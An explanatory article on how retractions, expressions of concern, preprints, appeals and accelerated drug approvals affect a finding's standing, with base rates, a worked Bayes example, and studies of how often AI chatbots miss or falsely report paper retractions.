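# How AI assistants should present provisional, appealed and retracted findings

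## What makes a finding provisional, appealed or retracted?

A finding's status is its current standing with the body that can confirm or withdraw it, and this can change after the finding is published. A scientific study may be unreviewed, under investigation by its journal, or withdrawn, and a legal ruling may be under appeal, suspended or annulled. A finding is provisional while a known process, such as peer review or an appeal, may still change it.

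Suppose someone asks an assistant whether apple cider vinegar helps people lose weight. In the spring of 2024, a good answer could have pointed to a new randomised trial. Abou-Khalil, Andary and El-Hayek (2024), in *Apple cider vinegar for weight management in Lebanese adolescents and young adults*, gave 120 overweight people aged 12 to 25 either a placebo or a daily dose of vinegar for twelve weeks. Average weight fell from 77.2 to 70.2 kg in the group on the largest dose, 15 mL, and hardly changed in the placebo group. On 23 September 2025, the journal retracted the paper, or formally withdrew it, and since then it has been wrong to cite this weight loss as evidence. A retracted paper normally stays readable, with a notice attached. The publisher, BMJ Group, explained that statisticians had failed to replicate the results and had found multiple analytical errors and irregularities in the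 data, and it asked journalists to stop using the findings.

It would also be wrong to answer that vinegar has been shown to do nothing. Shahmohammadi, Amiri Khosroshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vinegar Consumption and Health*, pooled other vinegar trials and found an average weight loss of about 1 kg. They graded the certainty of that figure as high, even though they rated all but six of their 38 trials as low quality. A fair answer today is that the trial with the striking result has been retracted and that other trials, most of them weak, suggest a small effect.

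### From preprint to retraction

Many papers first appear as preprints, which authors make public before peer review. Preprint servers such as medRxiv screen submissions only lightly and keep each dated version. For peer review, authors submit the paper to a journal, whose editor asks outside specialists for reports and then decides whether to publish. Peer review of the vinegar trial took two months, from 10 November 2023 to 10 January 2024. Reviewers usually judge a manuscript as written and seldom rerun its analysis, so a paper can pass with faults that only the raw data would reveal.

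The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation for journals and publishers, advises editors on how to handle faults found after publication, and it revised its retraction guidelines in September 2025. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* sets out the thresholds. A small error calls for a correction if it leaves the conclusions standing and involves no misconduct. Clear evidence of unreliable findings or of misconduct calls for a retraction. An editor issues an expression of concern, a notice that a paper may be unreliable, when the concerns are credible but the evidence is inconclusive or an investigation is still running.

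According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE wants an expression of concern whenever a credible worry will take some time to resolve, for example several months. The editor may later correct or retract the paper, find that nothing needs to change, or leave the notice in place permanently if the question can't be resolved.

Journals do not always issue an expression of concern before retracting a paper. James Heathers, a research integrity consultant, published an analysis of the vinegar trial's flaws in May 2024, and the journal retracted the paper sixteen months later. Critics' letters and comments appeared in the meantime, but Retraction Watch's *Study on apple cider vinegar for weight loss retracted* (2025) quotes the biostatistician Andrew Brown's complaint that the journal never posted an expression of concern. An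 assistant that checked the paper's official status in early 2025 would have seen no sign of a problem.

A paper can also pass through several of these stages and then return to peer review. In July 2024, *Nature* corrected a study from that year on the economic damage from climate change, because some rows of data had appeared as decimals instead of percentage points (Retraction Watch, 2025). Two published critiques followed in August 2025, and the authors retracted the study that December. According to a statement from PIK, the Potsdam institute where they work, their revisions had gone beyond what *Nature* would accept as a correction, so they planned to submit a new version for peer review (*Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025).

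The journal's editor decides whether to retract a paper. COPE advises, and its executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, says in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that it is not a regulator. She also says that editors judge whether a paper is credible, while the authors' institution judges intent and culpability. An editor who is confident that an article is unreliable need not wait for the university to finish investigating. A retraction notice alone therefore does not establish whether anyone was dishonest.

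Readers can check for a change of status first on the article's own page, where the journal should link its notice. Publishers should also record the change in the article's metadata, the machine-readable record that databases and search tools copy. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from a US standards body, covers how to create, transfer and display that record. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn papers, also has a database of retractions that anyone can download through Crossref, the registry that many publishers use for article identifiers.

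### Why a retraction does not show that a claim is false

COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) describe the purpose of retraction as correcting the literature, not punishing authors, and note that unreliable work can come from honest error as well as misconduct. Some of the grounds they accept concern the data (major error, fabrication or falsification). Others have little to do with whether the result is right, such as plagiarism, duplicate publication, copyright infringement and failure to disclose a major conflict of interest.

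An error invalidates the reported numbers, and how much of the argument it also invalidates depends on the case. The climate researchers accepted most of the criticism but maintained, in a statement that PIK (2025) sent to reporters, that their qualitative conclusions agree with the wider research literature. They have a stake in that claim, but a reader can check it against other studies. Fabricated data support nothing, so a claim that rested on them has only the support it had before the paper came out.

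Retracting a plagiarized copy of a paper is the clearest case of a retraction that leaves the original findings as strong as they were. Retraction Watch's *‘Shameless cheating’* (2026) reports on one such copy. Jane Medwell learned from a student in June 2026 that another author had republished her 2007 paper on handwriting almost word for word.

According to the 2020 edition of COPE's *Retraction guidelines*, a dispute over who deserves credit is not usually a reason to retract a paper if nobody doubts the findings. The 2025 guidance provides for retraction when a journal cannot verify who wrote a paper or has serious concerns about who is accountable for the research. Such problems are a common sign of a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated or low-quality manuscripts. They give a reader good grounds to distrust the paper but do not show that any particular sentence in it is untrue.

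A retraction removes one piece of support for a claim, and readers can tell from the reason for it how much support that was. The retraction may itself be challenged. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), for example, lists a lawsuit over a retraction concerning the abortion pill.

### From allegation to final judgment

Legal findings go through their own sequence of stages, whose names and rules vary between countries. European Union competition law, under which the European Commission can investigate and fine companies, has all the stages.

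| Stage | Who acts | Effect | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation | A complainant, regulator or prosecutor | Starts the matter and establishes nothing | Complaint, charge sheet or press release |
| Investigation | The authority | Gathers evidence; no finding yet | The authority's case register |
| Decision | The authority or a first court | Makes a finding and usually binds the parties | The published decision |
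| Appeal | Usually the losing party | Asks a higher body to review the decision | The court's docket |
| Stay | Usually a court | Suspends the decision during the challenge | An order on the docket |
| Annulment | A court | Deprives the decision of legal effect | The judgment |
| Final judgment | The last court to rule | Leaves no ordinary appeal | The judgment and the docket |

Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a challenge in the EU courts does not by itself suspend a decision, and a company that wants a stay must ask for one. In German criminal law, by contrast, the state cannot enforce a sentence until the conviction is final. Whether a decision "under appeal" applies today therefore depends on the jurisdiction and on whether a court has granted a stay. An annulment may be provisional too, since the losing side can often appeal against it. US lawyers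 speak of a court "vacating" or "reversing" a ruling, and they use a citator, such as Shepard's or KeyCite, to check how later courts have treated it.

A court ruling becomes final, in all but exceptional cases, once the last court has ruled or the time for an appeal has run out, but no journal ever declares a paper final. Peer review ends one kind of provisional status, yet a published paper can still be corrected or retracted at any time. For example, *The Lancet* issued an expression of concern about a case report on codeine and breastfeeding, and then retracted it, about twenty years after the infant death it described became a standard warning. Retraction Watch's *Guest post* looks back on the case. The base rate at which findings are overturned differs a great deal between kinds of finding.

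### Declared status, evidence and legal force

A label such as "retracted" or "under appeal" can conflate what the responsible body has declared, how strong the evidence is, and whether a decision currently has legal force. The confusion is easy to miss because the three are often consistent.

In 2026, the official status of a paper on chatbots did not match the evidence for its finding. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of that time, reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%. According to the journal's notice, as summarised in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and a code-merging error had put extraneous rows into the public dataset. The researchers said that a corrected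 analysis gave results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size, but *Science* was still checking this. Better evidence came from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. In September 2026 the researchers deposited corrected data (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024, *Data from*), in which the effect was still about 20%. The vinegar trial was the reverse case in the summer of 2024, with a clean official record but very poor evidence.

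A finding whose declared status is "under appeal" can still have legal force. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominant position. Intel challenged the decision in court but paid the fine while the case went on. The decision remained in force for more than a decade, until the EU's General Court annulled the fine in January 2022. The Commission appealed and lost in October 2024. In 2015, an assistant would have been wrong to tell a user either that the fine did not apply because of the appeal or that the matter was settled.

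When a court annuls a decision for a defect of form, the decision loses its legal force, but the evidence behind it doesn't change. In 2010 the European Commission fined eleven airlines about €799 million for fixing cargo surcharges. In December 2015 the General Court annulled the fines of the airlines that had sued, because the decision's reasoning contradicted its operative part. The court did not rule on whether there had been a cartel, and in March 2017 the Commission adopted a new decision against the airlines.

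### What an assistant has to go on

An assistant can answer from its training data or from documents it fetches when someone asks. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the assistant's language model until the model predicts the text of an enormous collection of documents well. The model does not store those documents as files it can open. When the assistant answers from training data, its description of a paper comes from patterns left by the paper itself, if the collection included it, and by what other people wrote about it.

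A model's training data ends at a date called the training cutoff. A model with a cutoff of June 2025 could have learned the vinegar result from the paper and press coverage, but not that the journal would retract the paper in September. Unless the model gets newer information, it can only repeat the old status or warn that the status may have changed.

Retrieval is the usual remedy. The assistant's software searches for documents relevant to the question and gives their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. That answer can be only as current as the documents. BMJ Group's *Apple cider vinegar aids weight management in obesity small clinical trial suggests*, originally the press release for the vinegar trial, now carries a warning that the paper has been retracted, but a PDF of the trial downloaded in April 2024 does not. A search may also return *Effect of Apple Cider Vinegar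 Intake on Body Composition in Humans* (Castagna, Ferro and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis published four days before the retraction that includes the trial among its ten. A model that receives only the old PDF and the meta-analysis has two documents supporting the claim and no indication that the trial was retracted.

A distant training cutoff doesn't explain every failure either. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal report that when they asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, it recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant study. ChatGPT called the paper peer-reviewed but didn't mention that the journal had retracted it. The retraction was in April 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT existed. This is a missed flag, an answer that uses a withdrawn or overturned finding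 without saying so.

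## How often are provisional findings overturned?

An assistant that cannot look up a finding's current status can still use the base rate, the share of similar findings that are later overturned. Journals have retracted about one in 800 papers published in 2021. The rate was much higher in the largest early study of expressions of concern, where about one in four of the biomedical papers that had received one were later retracted. When a large psychology project repeated 100 published studies, more than half of the results did not replicate.

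### Preprints

Most preprints that reach a journal keep their main conclusion. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with those of the journal versions. The preprints appeared on the biomedical servers bioRxiv and medRxiv from September 2019 onwards and in journals by the end of April 2020. Four annotators marked each change in meaning and graded its effect on the conclusions. A main conclusion changed outright in 15 of the 87 preprints on COVID-19 (17.2%) and in 7 of the 97 on other subjects (7.2%). Only one of the 184 papers contradicted its preprint.

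The 7.2% rests on only seven cases, so the true rate for non-COVID preprints of this kind could plausibly lie anywhere between about 4% and 14%. The sample also leaves out most preprints. Journals had by then published only 3% of the non-COVID preprints posted in the period and 4% of those on COVID-19, so the sample includes only preprints that were published quickly. The 7.2% does not describe preprints that have gone three years without a journal version, which may well be less reliable. It also does not measure the effect of peer review, since some authors post a preprint only after they have answered a first round of reviewers.

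Preprints about treatments changed more often. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* covers 139 studies that had more than one public version. The conclusion in the abstract changed in 33 (24%). In 29 (21%), the estimated effect changed by at least 10% or a result crossed the usual threshold of statistical significance. Some of these changes appeared between two versions of the same preprint, before any journal had published it.

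Outright withdrawal is much rarer. *WithdrarXiv* (Rao et al., 2024) collected just over 14,000 papers withdrawn up to September 2024 from arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. The server then held roughly 2.5 million papers, so the withdrawal rate was about 0.6%. Authors who lose faith in a preprint can also leave it up, so a low withdrawal rate is only weak evidence that preprints are sound.

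### Published papers

*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) gives the best general figure for retractions. Of 107 million journal articles and conference papers published from 1992 to 2021, a bibliographic database listed about 31,000 (0.03%) as retracted as of October 2025. The rate for papers published in 2021 was 0.12%, and the risk per paper doubled about every 5.6 years over the whole period.

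The rate for newer papers may be higher. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) reports that journals had already retracted about 12,000 papers published in 2022, a record for a single publication year. It counts over 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, over 10,000 in 2024 and over 9,000 in the part of 2025 it covers. Other counts put the 2023 peak nearer 10,000, so the yearly totals are rough.

Retraction rates differ widely between publishers. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions from 1997 to early 2026. Elsevier had retracted about 4 of every 10,000 papers, Springer Nature 9 and PLoS 27. Hindawi had retracted 320, or 3.2%, most of them in a mass clean-up around the time Wiley bought the company. A high rate can therefore mean that a publisher put out many bad papers, searched for them, or both. The general rate of 0.12% would be far too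 low a starting estimate of the chance of retraction for a paper from a Hindawi journal of those years.

A paper is much more likely to be retracted once a journal has issued an expression of concern about it. Vaught, Jordan and Bastian (2017), in *Concern noted*, found 300 biomedical papers that had received one between 1985 and August 2016. By that December, journals had retracted 25% of them, a median of 263 days after the notice. That figure probably somewhat understates the risk for a newly flagged paper, because half of the notices dated from 2014 or later, leaving little time to resolve some cases, and a single blanket notice covered 41 of the papers. Journals retracted 29% of the 99 papers flagged after that blanket notice, between August 2014 and August 2016. An older survey by Grieneisen and Zhang, *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, found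 that 19 of 58 flagged papers, or about a third, had been retracted.

Few of the other papers were cleared. In the 2014–16 group, 31% of cases were still open, and Retraction Watch's *Stuck in limbo* reports that the expression of concern was the final action in another 28%. Journals formally withdrew only 6 of the 221 original notices.

Retractions are a poor guide to how often published findings are wrong, so one has to look at attempts to repeat the work. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. The original studies reported a statistically significant result 97% of the time, but the repeats did so only 36% of the time. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015,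 with more success; 13 replicated and 8 (38%) did not.

A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding false, since the second study can miss a real effect or differ from the first in an important way. But the gap between 0.12% and 38% or 64% is far too wide for these reasons to explain. Journals don't normally retract an honest paper because a replication failed, so the official record for most findings that fail to replicate doesn't show the failure.

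### Court rulings, EU decisions and drug approvals

For US courts, the usual figure is that about 7.8% of lower-court decisions are later reversed on appeal. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Edwards (2019) for this figure and gives it as one reason for not building a search tool on case law alone. Despite the wording, the 7.8% is more likely a share of decided appeals than of all decisions, because losing parties never appeal most rulings and the federal courts of appeals reverse somewhat under a tenth of the cases they decide on the merits. If so, the rate is suitable for a pending appeal but too high for a ruling that nobody has challenged. It also doesn't cover precedents that a higher court overrules years later in a different case.

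There is no single comparable rate for EU decisions, because the rate depends on whether one counts decisions, companies or the amount of the fines. One Commission decision can fine a dozen companies, each of which may sue separately, and the General Court can annul the whole decision, annul part of it or only reduce a fine. In the air cargo case, Qantas remained bound by the decision because it had not sued. Intel and air cargo are also well known partly because the Commission lost, so they are a bad basis for estimating how often it loses. An assistant asked about a pending EU case should not apply the American 7.8% to it.

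Drug approvals can be provisional too. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration lets a company sell a drug based on an indirect measure, such as tumour shrinkage, provided that the company runs further trials to confirm a benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). Yet 29 (63%) had become regular approvals, 10 (22%) had been withdrawn and 7 were still undecided. Approvals were withdrawn much less often than a benefit had not been shown, just as papers are retracted much less often than their findings fail to replicate.

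### Why a base rate does not fit a single case

Each of these rates leaves something out, and the omissions are large enough to change the answer.

| Finding | Rate | Sample | What the rate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint with a major change in its conclusion | 7.2%, or 17.2% on COVID-19 | 184 biomedical pairs, 2019–20 (Brierley and colleagues) | Preprints published slowly or never |
| Preprint withdrawn | About 0.6% | arXiv up to September 2024 (Rao and colleagues) | Preprints that authors abandoned without withdrawing them |
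| Published paper retracted | 0.12% | Papers from 2021, all fields (Venturini and colleagues) | Later retractions and undetected faults |
| Flagged paper later retracted | 25% | 300 biomedical papers, notices from 1985–2016 (Vaught and colleagues) | The outcome of cases still open |
| Published result not replicated | 64% in psychology, 38% in social science | 100 studies from 2008; 21 from 2010–15 | Other fields and journals |
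| US ruling reversed | About 7.8% | Probably decided appeals (Edwards) | Rulings that nobody appealed |
| EU decision annulled | No single rate | Depends on the unit counted | Unchallenged decisions |
| Cancer drug benefit not confirmed | 57% | 46 accelerated approvals, 2013–17 (Liu and colleagues) | Drugs for other diseases |

Selection affects nearly every row. People tend to appeal when a lot is at stake or when they think they can win, and many settle before the court rules. Editors issue expressions of concern about papers that someone has already examined closely, and some publishers use them far more than others. In Oppenlaender's data, expressions of concern make up 27% of the entries for SAGE, while IEEE has one expression of concern and more than 10,000 retractions. The 25% therefore combines publishers that flag papers early with publishers that rarely do.

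Retractions also often take years. Venturini and colleagues put the median delay at about two years for papers from the last decade, and Oppenlaender found medians ranging from 41 days at IEEE to 4.3 years at PLoS. A paper published six months ago has hardly had time to be retracted, so the lack of a retraction is weak evidence that its findings are sound. The delay also makes retraction rates for the most recent years look lower than they will eventually be, which is why Venturini and colleagues stopped at 2021.

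Faults that nobody has found, or that someone has reported without result, are the hardest to allow for. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes what happened after critics reported 891 papers, mostly over possible false data. Of the 210 journals concerned, 156 had not reached a conclusion on any paper. *Fertility and Sterility*, one of the more active journals, had resolved 22 of its 57 cases, after a median of 31 months. Publishers do not always check papers even when there is a known history of misconduct. *Ten Years later* (2023) follows 300 papers by a research group that already had many retractions. The first complaints dated from 2013, but by April 2023 publishers had still not assessed 91 of the papers.

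More scrutiny raises the measured retraction rate even if the science stays the same. In Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates*, Retraction Watch cofounder Ivan Oransky compares this to cancer screening, where a disease seems rare until doctors start to test for it. Oransky and the cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne think journals should retract more papers than they do, but expect flawed research to remain a small part of the literature. The replication results are less encouraging, but Oransky and Byrne are referring to papers bad enough to retract, and an honest study can fail to replicate because its sample was small.

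The rates will also shift with editorial policy. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* (2026) recommends that journals publish interim notices while they review a paper. If many do, more sound papers will temporarily carry a notice, and the share of flagged papers that are later retracted should fall.

### Updating a base rate with Bayes' rule

Readers often know a little more about a finding than what kind it is. For example, someone who asks how likely a US ruling is to be reversed may know that a court has just granted a stay. US courts consider the appellant's chance of winning when they decide on a stay, along with the harm that waiting would do, so the stay is some evidence that the ruling will be reversed.

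Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often courts grant a stay in cases that end in reversal than in other cases. The base rate below is the 7.8% from Edwards, read as a share of appeals, and the likelihood ratios are assumptions.

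If the ratio is 4, courts grant stays four times as often in appeals that end in reversal as in those that do not, for example in 20% of the first group and 5% of the second. Out of 1,000 appeals, 78 end in reversal and 922 do not, so courts would stay 15.6 rulings that are later reversed and 46.1 that survive. The chance that a stayed ruling is reversed is then 15.6 out of 61.7, or 25%. The formula gives the same answer: the old odds are 78/922, or 0.085, and multiplying them by 4 gives odds of 0.338, which correspond to a probability of 0.338/1.338, or 25%.

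If the ratio is 10, so that courts grant stays in 20% of the first group but only 2% of the second, the new odds are 0.846 and the probability is 46%. With a ratio of 2, the probability is 14%. All three ratios are believable, yet they give very different probabilities. The base rate matters just as much. If the true reversal rate for this type of case were twice as high, at 15.6%, a ratio of 4 would give 43% instead of 25%.

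An assistant that told the user "25%" would thus mostly be reporting its own guess about stays. It could more safely say that the stay makes a reversal more likely, and add that, from a base rate of 7.8%, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed about 12 for reversal to become more likely than not.

Vaught and colleagues found that 25% of papers with an expression of concern were later retracted, compared with a general retraction rate of 0.12%. The odds of retraction therefore rise from 0.0012 to 0.33, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 280. The ratio is only a rough estimate because the two rates come from different periods and fields, but it shows that an expression of concern is very strong evidence that a retraction will follow. The 25% already accounts for the expression of concern, so multiplying its odds by the ratio would count the same evidence twice.

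### Which statuses should change a reader's confidence?

A retraction should change a reader's confidence in a finding the most, because journals hardly ever reverse one. Oppenlaender's data contain 98 reinstatements, 86 of them at Elsevier, against 46,087 retractions. Readers should normally give a retracted paper no weight as evidence.

An expression of concern should also greatly change how an assistant presents a paper. It raises the risk of retraction from about one in 800 to at least one in four, which is too high to base a medical or financial decision on that paper alone. Retraction is still less likely than not, at least on the figures up to 2016.

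An appeal should lower confidence in a finding only slightly. Losing parties appeal for many reasons, and if the 7.8% figure is roughly right, US appeal courts reverse fewer than one in ten of the rulings they review. A stay should lower confidence more than an appeal does, though the difference can't be estimated precisely. An annulment should lower it far more than either.

A preprint deserves slightly less confidence than a single published study in the same field. Few preprints reverse their conclusions before journal publication, and the published study may also fail to replicate. Confidence should be lower still when a preprint reports on a treatment studied during an epidemic, or when it has gone years without a journal version. Doctors may prescribe a drug that has accelerated approval, but there should still be considerable doubt about whether it helps patients live longer or better.

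A record free of corrections and expressions of concern should raise confidence least of all. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a review of 887 retracted papers on possible markers of disease, found that only 40 had carried either notice before retraction. Even if no sound paper in that field ever received such a notice, the absence of one would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, which would lower a 10% risk of retraction only to 9.6%.

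## Do AI assistants notice that a paper has been retracted?

AI assistants often fail to mention that a journal has retracted a paper, even a famous one. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, a model that graded retracted papers never mentioned the retractions, and three models that were asked directly missed more than 80% of them. Nine free assistants did better in a different test in mid-2025, but even the best, ChatGPT 5, handled only 8 of 15 retracted papers without a mistake. Some chatbots also made the opposite error and called sound papers retracted. Most of these models now have successors, so these rates may not hold for current assistants.

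### When the user doesn't ask about retraction

People who ask about a paper seldom ask whether the journal has retracted it. In Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, the information scientist Mike Thelwall gave this as the reason his team left that question out of their first test. The test, reported in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025), used 217 papers that had drawn unusual attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Journals had retracted most of them. The others had a correction, an expression of concern or serious criticism on a site such as PubPeer, where researchers comment on published work.

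In September 2024 the team asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade each paper 30 times on the four-star scale that the UK uses to assess university research. The model saw only the title and abstract and had no web access. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or the error behind it. For 73% of the papers the average grade was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). The model mostly marked down the 27 lowest-graded papers for general weaknesses, such as a lack of novelty, and described the topic as controversial in only five cases.

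The training cutoff of 1 October 2023 explains little of this, because the first serious concerns appeared after that date for only eight of the 217 papers. The researchers also accidentally submitted two papers with the retraction notice in place of the abstract, and these received average grades of 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model may have taken the notices into account, although a notice also contains very little research to grade.

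Grading is an indirect test, so the team also asked the model directly about the findings. They extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers, such as that green coffee extract reduces obesity, and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers whose only fault was duplicate publication or an ethical violation. Of the 610 answers, 44% called the claim true, 13% called it partly true and almost 10% called it consistent with research. Only 1% called it false. The remaining answers expressed some kind of doubt.

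Some of these claims may be true despite the retractions, but the model also endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of that species is a forgery, and the paper was retracted in 2012. The model was more careful about some public health claims. Of the five claims it doubted in all ten answers, three were about COVID-19. The percentages are approximate because the two people who classified the answers agreed only moderately.

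ChatGPT did better in a test with the larger model GPT-4o. A team that included Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee asked it questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging, and published the results in the *Journal of Advanced Research* in May 2025. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The two answers that lacked a warning are 10% of the 21 questions, but 40% of the answers that used a retracted paper. The 40% is the better measure of how ChatGPT treats a retracted paper once it has found one, but it is based on only five answers.

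In June 2025 the magazine put questions based on the same 21 papers to four tools advertised for research. Elicit referred to 5 of the retracted papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18. None of the four tools mentioned a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and cited only 5 of the papers when the magazine repeated the test in August.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT based 74 answers on a retracted paper and mentioned the retraction in 46 of them. Grok based 69 answers on a retracted paper and mentioned the retraction in 32. ChatGPT therefore failed to mention the retraction in about 38% of the answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok in about 54%. DeepSeek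 used a retracted paper only once, without a warning, but in 82 of its 93 answers it made up a reference instead.

### When the user asks directly

A direct question should be easier, because the assistant doesn't have to raise the subject itself. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, April 2026) tested this with the 161 papers from the earlier set that journals had retracted before October 2023. Thelwall gave each paper's title and abstract to three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and asked whether the paper had been retracted. The models had no web access, but their training data extended at least nine months past the last retraction.

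OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). They tended to recognise the same ones. All three were right about 14 papers, compared with about 0.5 expected if their answers had been unrelated, and all three were wrong about 125. So the models had learned about only a small share of the retractions, even though the papers were famous.

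When a model answered "no", the reason it gave was often that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction. It seems to have checked the prompt for a notice instead of using anything it had learned in training. In many cases, the training data may have contained little about the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found that 79% of the retracted papers in one public training corpus appeared without any mention of the retraction.

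Even when the models correctly identified a retraction, they usually gave partly or completely wrong reasons for it, and when they gave a volume number, it was almost always wrong. Gemma, for instance, correctly identified a paper on superconductivity near room temperature as retracted but gave data fabrication as the reason. The passage Thelwall quotes from the journal's notice refers to the origin of the materials, the measurements and the processing of the data, and does not allege fabrication.

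In April 2025, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted, as a busy author might do with a reference list. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes the experiment. The list included the 50 most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher with the most retractions in Retraction Watch's ranking. It also included his 50 most cited unretracted papers and 32 publications by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers.

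### Sound papers called retracted

A chatbot could have found all fifty of those retracted papers by labelling every paper under the name Boldt as retracted, so the answers on the other 82 matter just as much. On average, the chatbots wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers, or about nine of fifty, and about 4.5% of the papers by other people named Boldt, or one or two of 32. The difference suggests that the chatbots relied partly on Boldt's reputation. Overall, about 30% or more of the papers they called retracted were sound.

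Thelwall measured false flags on a much larger and more ordinary sample, 34,070 sound papers from eight journals published by MDPI. Given the full text, the models wrongly called a paper retracted 55 times and correctly said it was not 48,977 times, a false-flag rate of 0.11%. Given only the title and abstract, they made 28 false flags, a rate of 0.06%. Both rates count only the answers that Thelwall could read. In another 46,968 full-text cases, nearly half of the total, the models gave no answer or ignored the requested format, and nobody knows how many of these would have been false flags.

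The false flags could be convincing. The prompt asked for a copy of the retraction notice, and the models often wrote one. For a paper in the journal *Fractal and Fractional*, one model produced a notice attributed to a different journal, with a volume number, a list of earlier articles that the paper had supposedly plagiarised and a reference to the COPE guidelines. Everything in it was false except the paper's title. Such a notice gives a user more reason to believe the answer than a bare "yes" would, so a notice from an assistant without web access should not count as evidence until the user has found it on the journal's site.

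Yao and colleagues found no false flags when they asked their three models about 20 sound papers. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a model that wrongly flagged 10% of sound papers would still make no mistakes on 20 of them about one time in eight.

Because retraction is so rare, even a low false-flag rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose a user checks 100,000 ordinary papers, of which 120 have been retracted (the 0.12% rate for papers from 2021). At the average rates in Thelwall's test with titles and abstracts, the models would correctly flag about 18 of the 120 and wrongly flag about 57 sound papers, so about one flag in four would be right. At the rates Metze and colleagues found, including a 4.5% false-flag rate, a chatbot would flag at most 60 retracted papers and about 4,500 sound ones, so at best about one flag in 75 would be right. The 4.5% may be too high for ordinary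 papers, since the sound papers in that test were by authors who shared a name with Boldt. In either case, an assistant's flag is a reason to check the journal's page, but not enough reason to drop a paper.

### Nine free tools and a strict scoring rule

The broadest comparison of products is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026). Between June and September 2025, the researchers tested the free versions of six general assistants (ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 5, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity) and three research tools (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus). They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025. The selection included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism and an early trial of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19.

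For each paper, the researchers asked each tool for an overview of publications on the paper's keywords, relevant articles on its topic and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether it had been retracted, and finally why. The last question reveals the retraction, but only after the tool has answered whether there was one. A tool handled a paper fully correctly if it got all five answers right.

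ChatGPT 5 did this for 8 of the 15 papers, Claude for 7, ChatGPT 4 and Gemini for 6 each, Perplexity for 5 and Copilot for 4. The three research tools never did. With only 15 papers, the difference between ChatGPT 5 and Claude is too small to be meaningful, and ChatGPT 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%. The gap between the general assistants and the research tools is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

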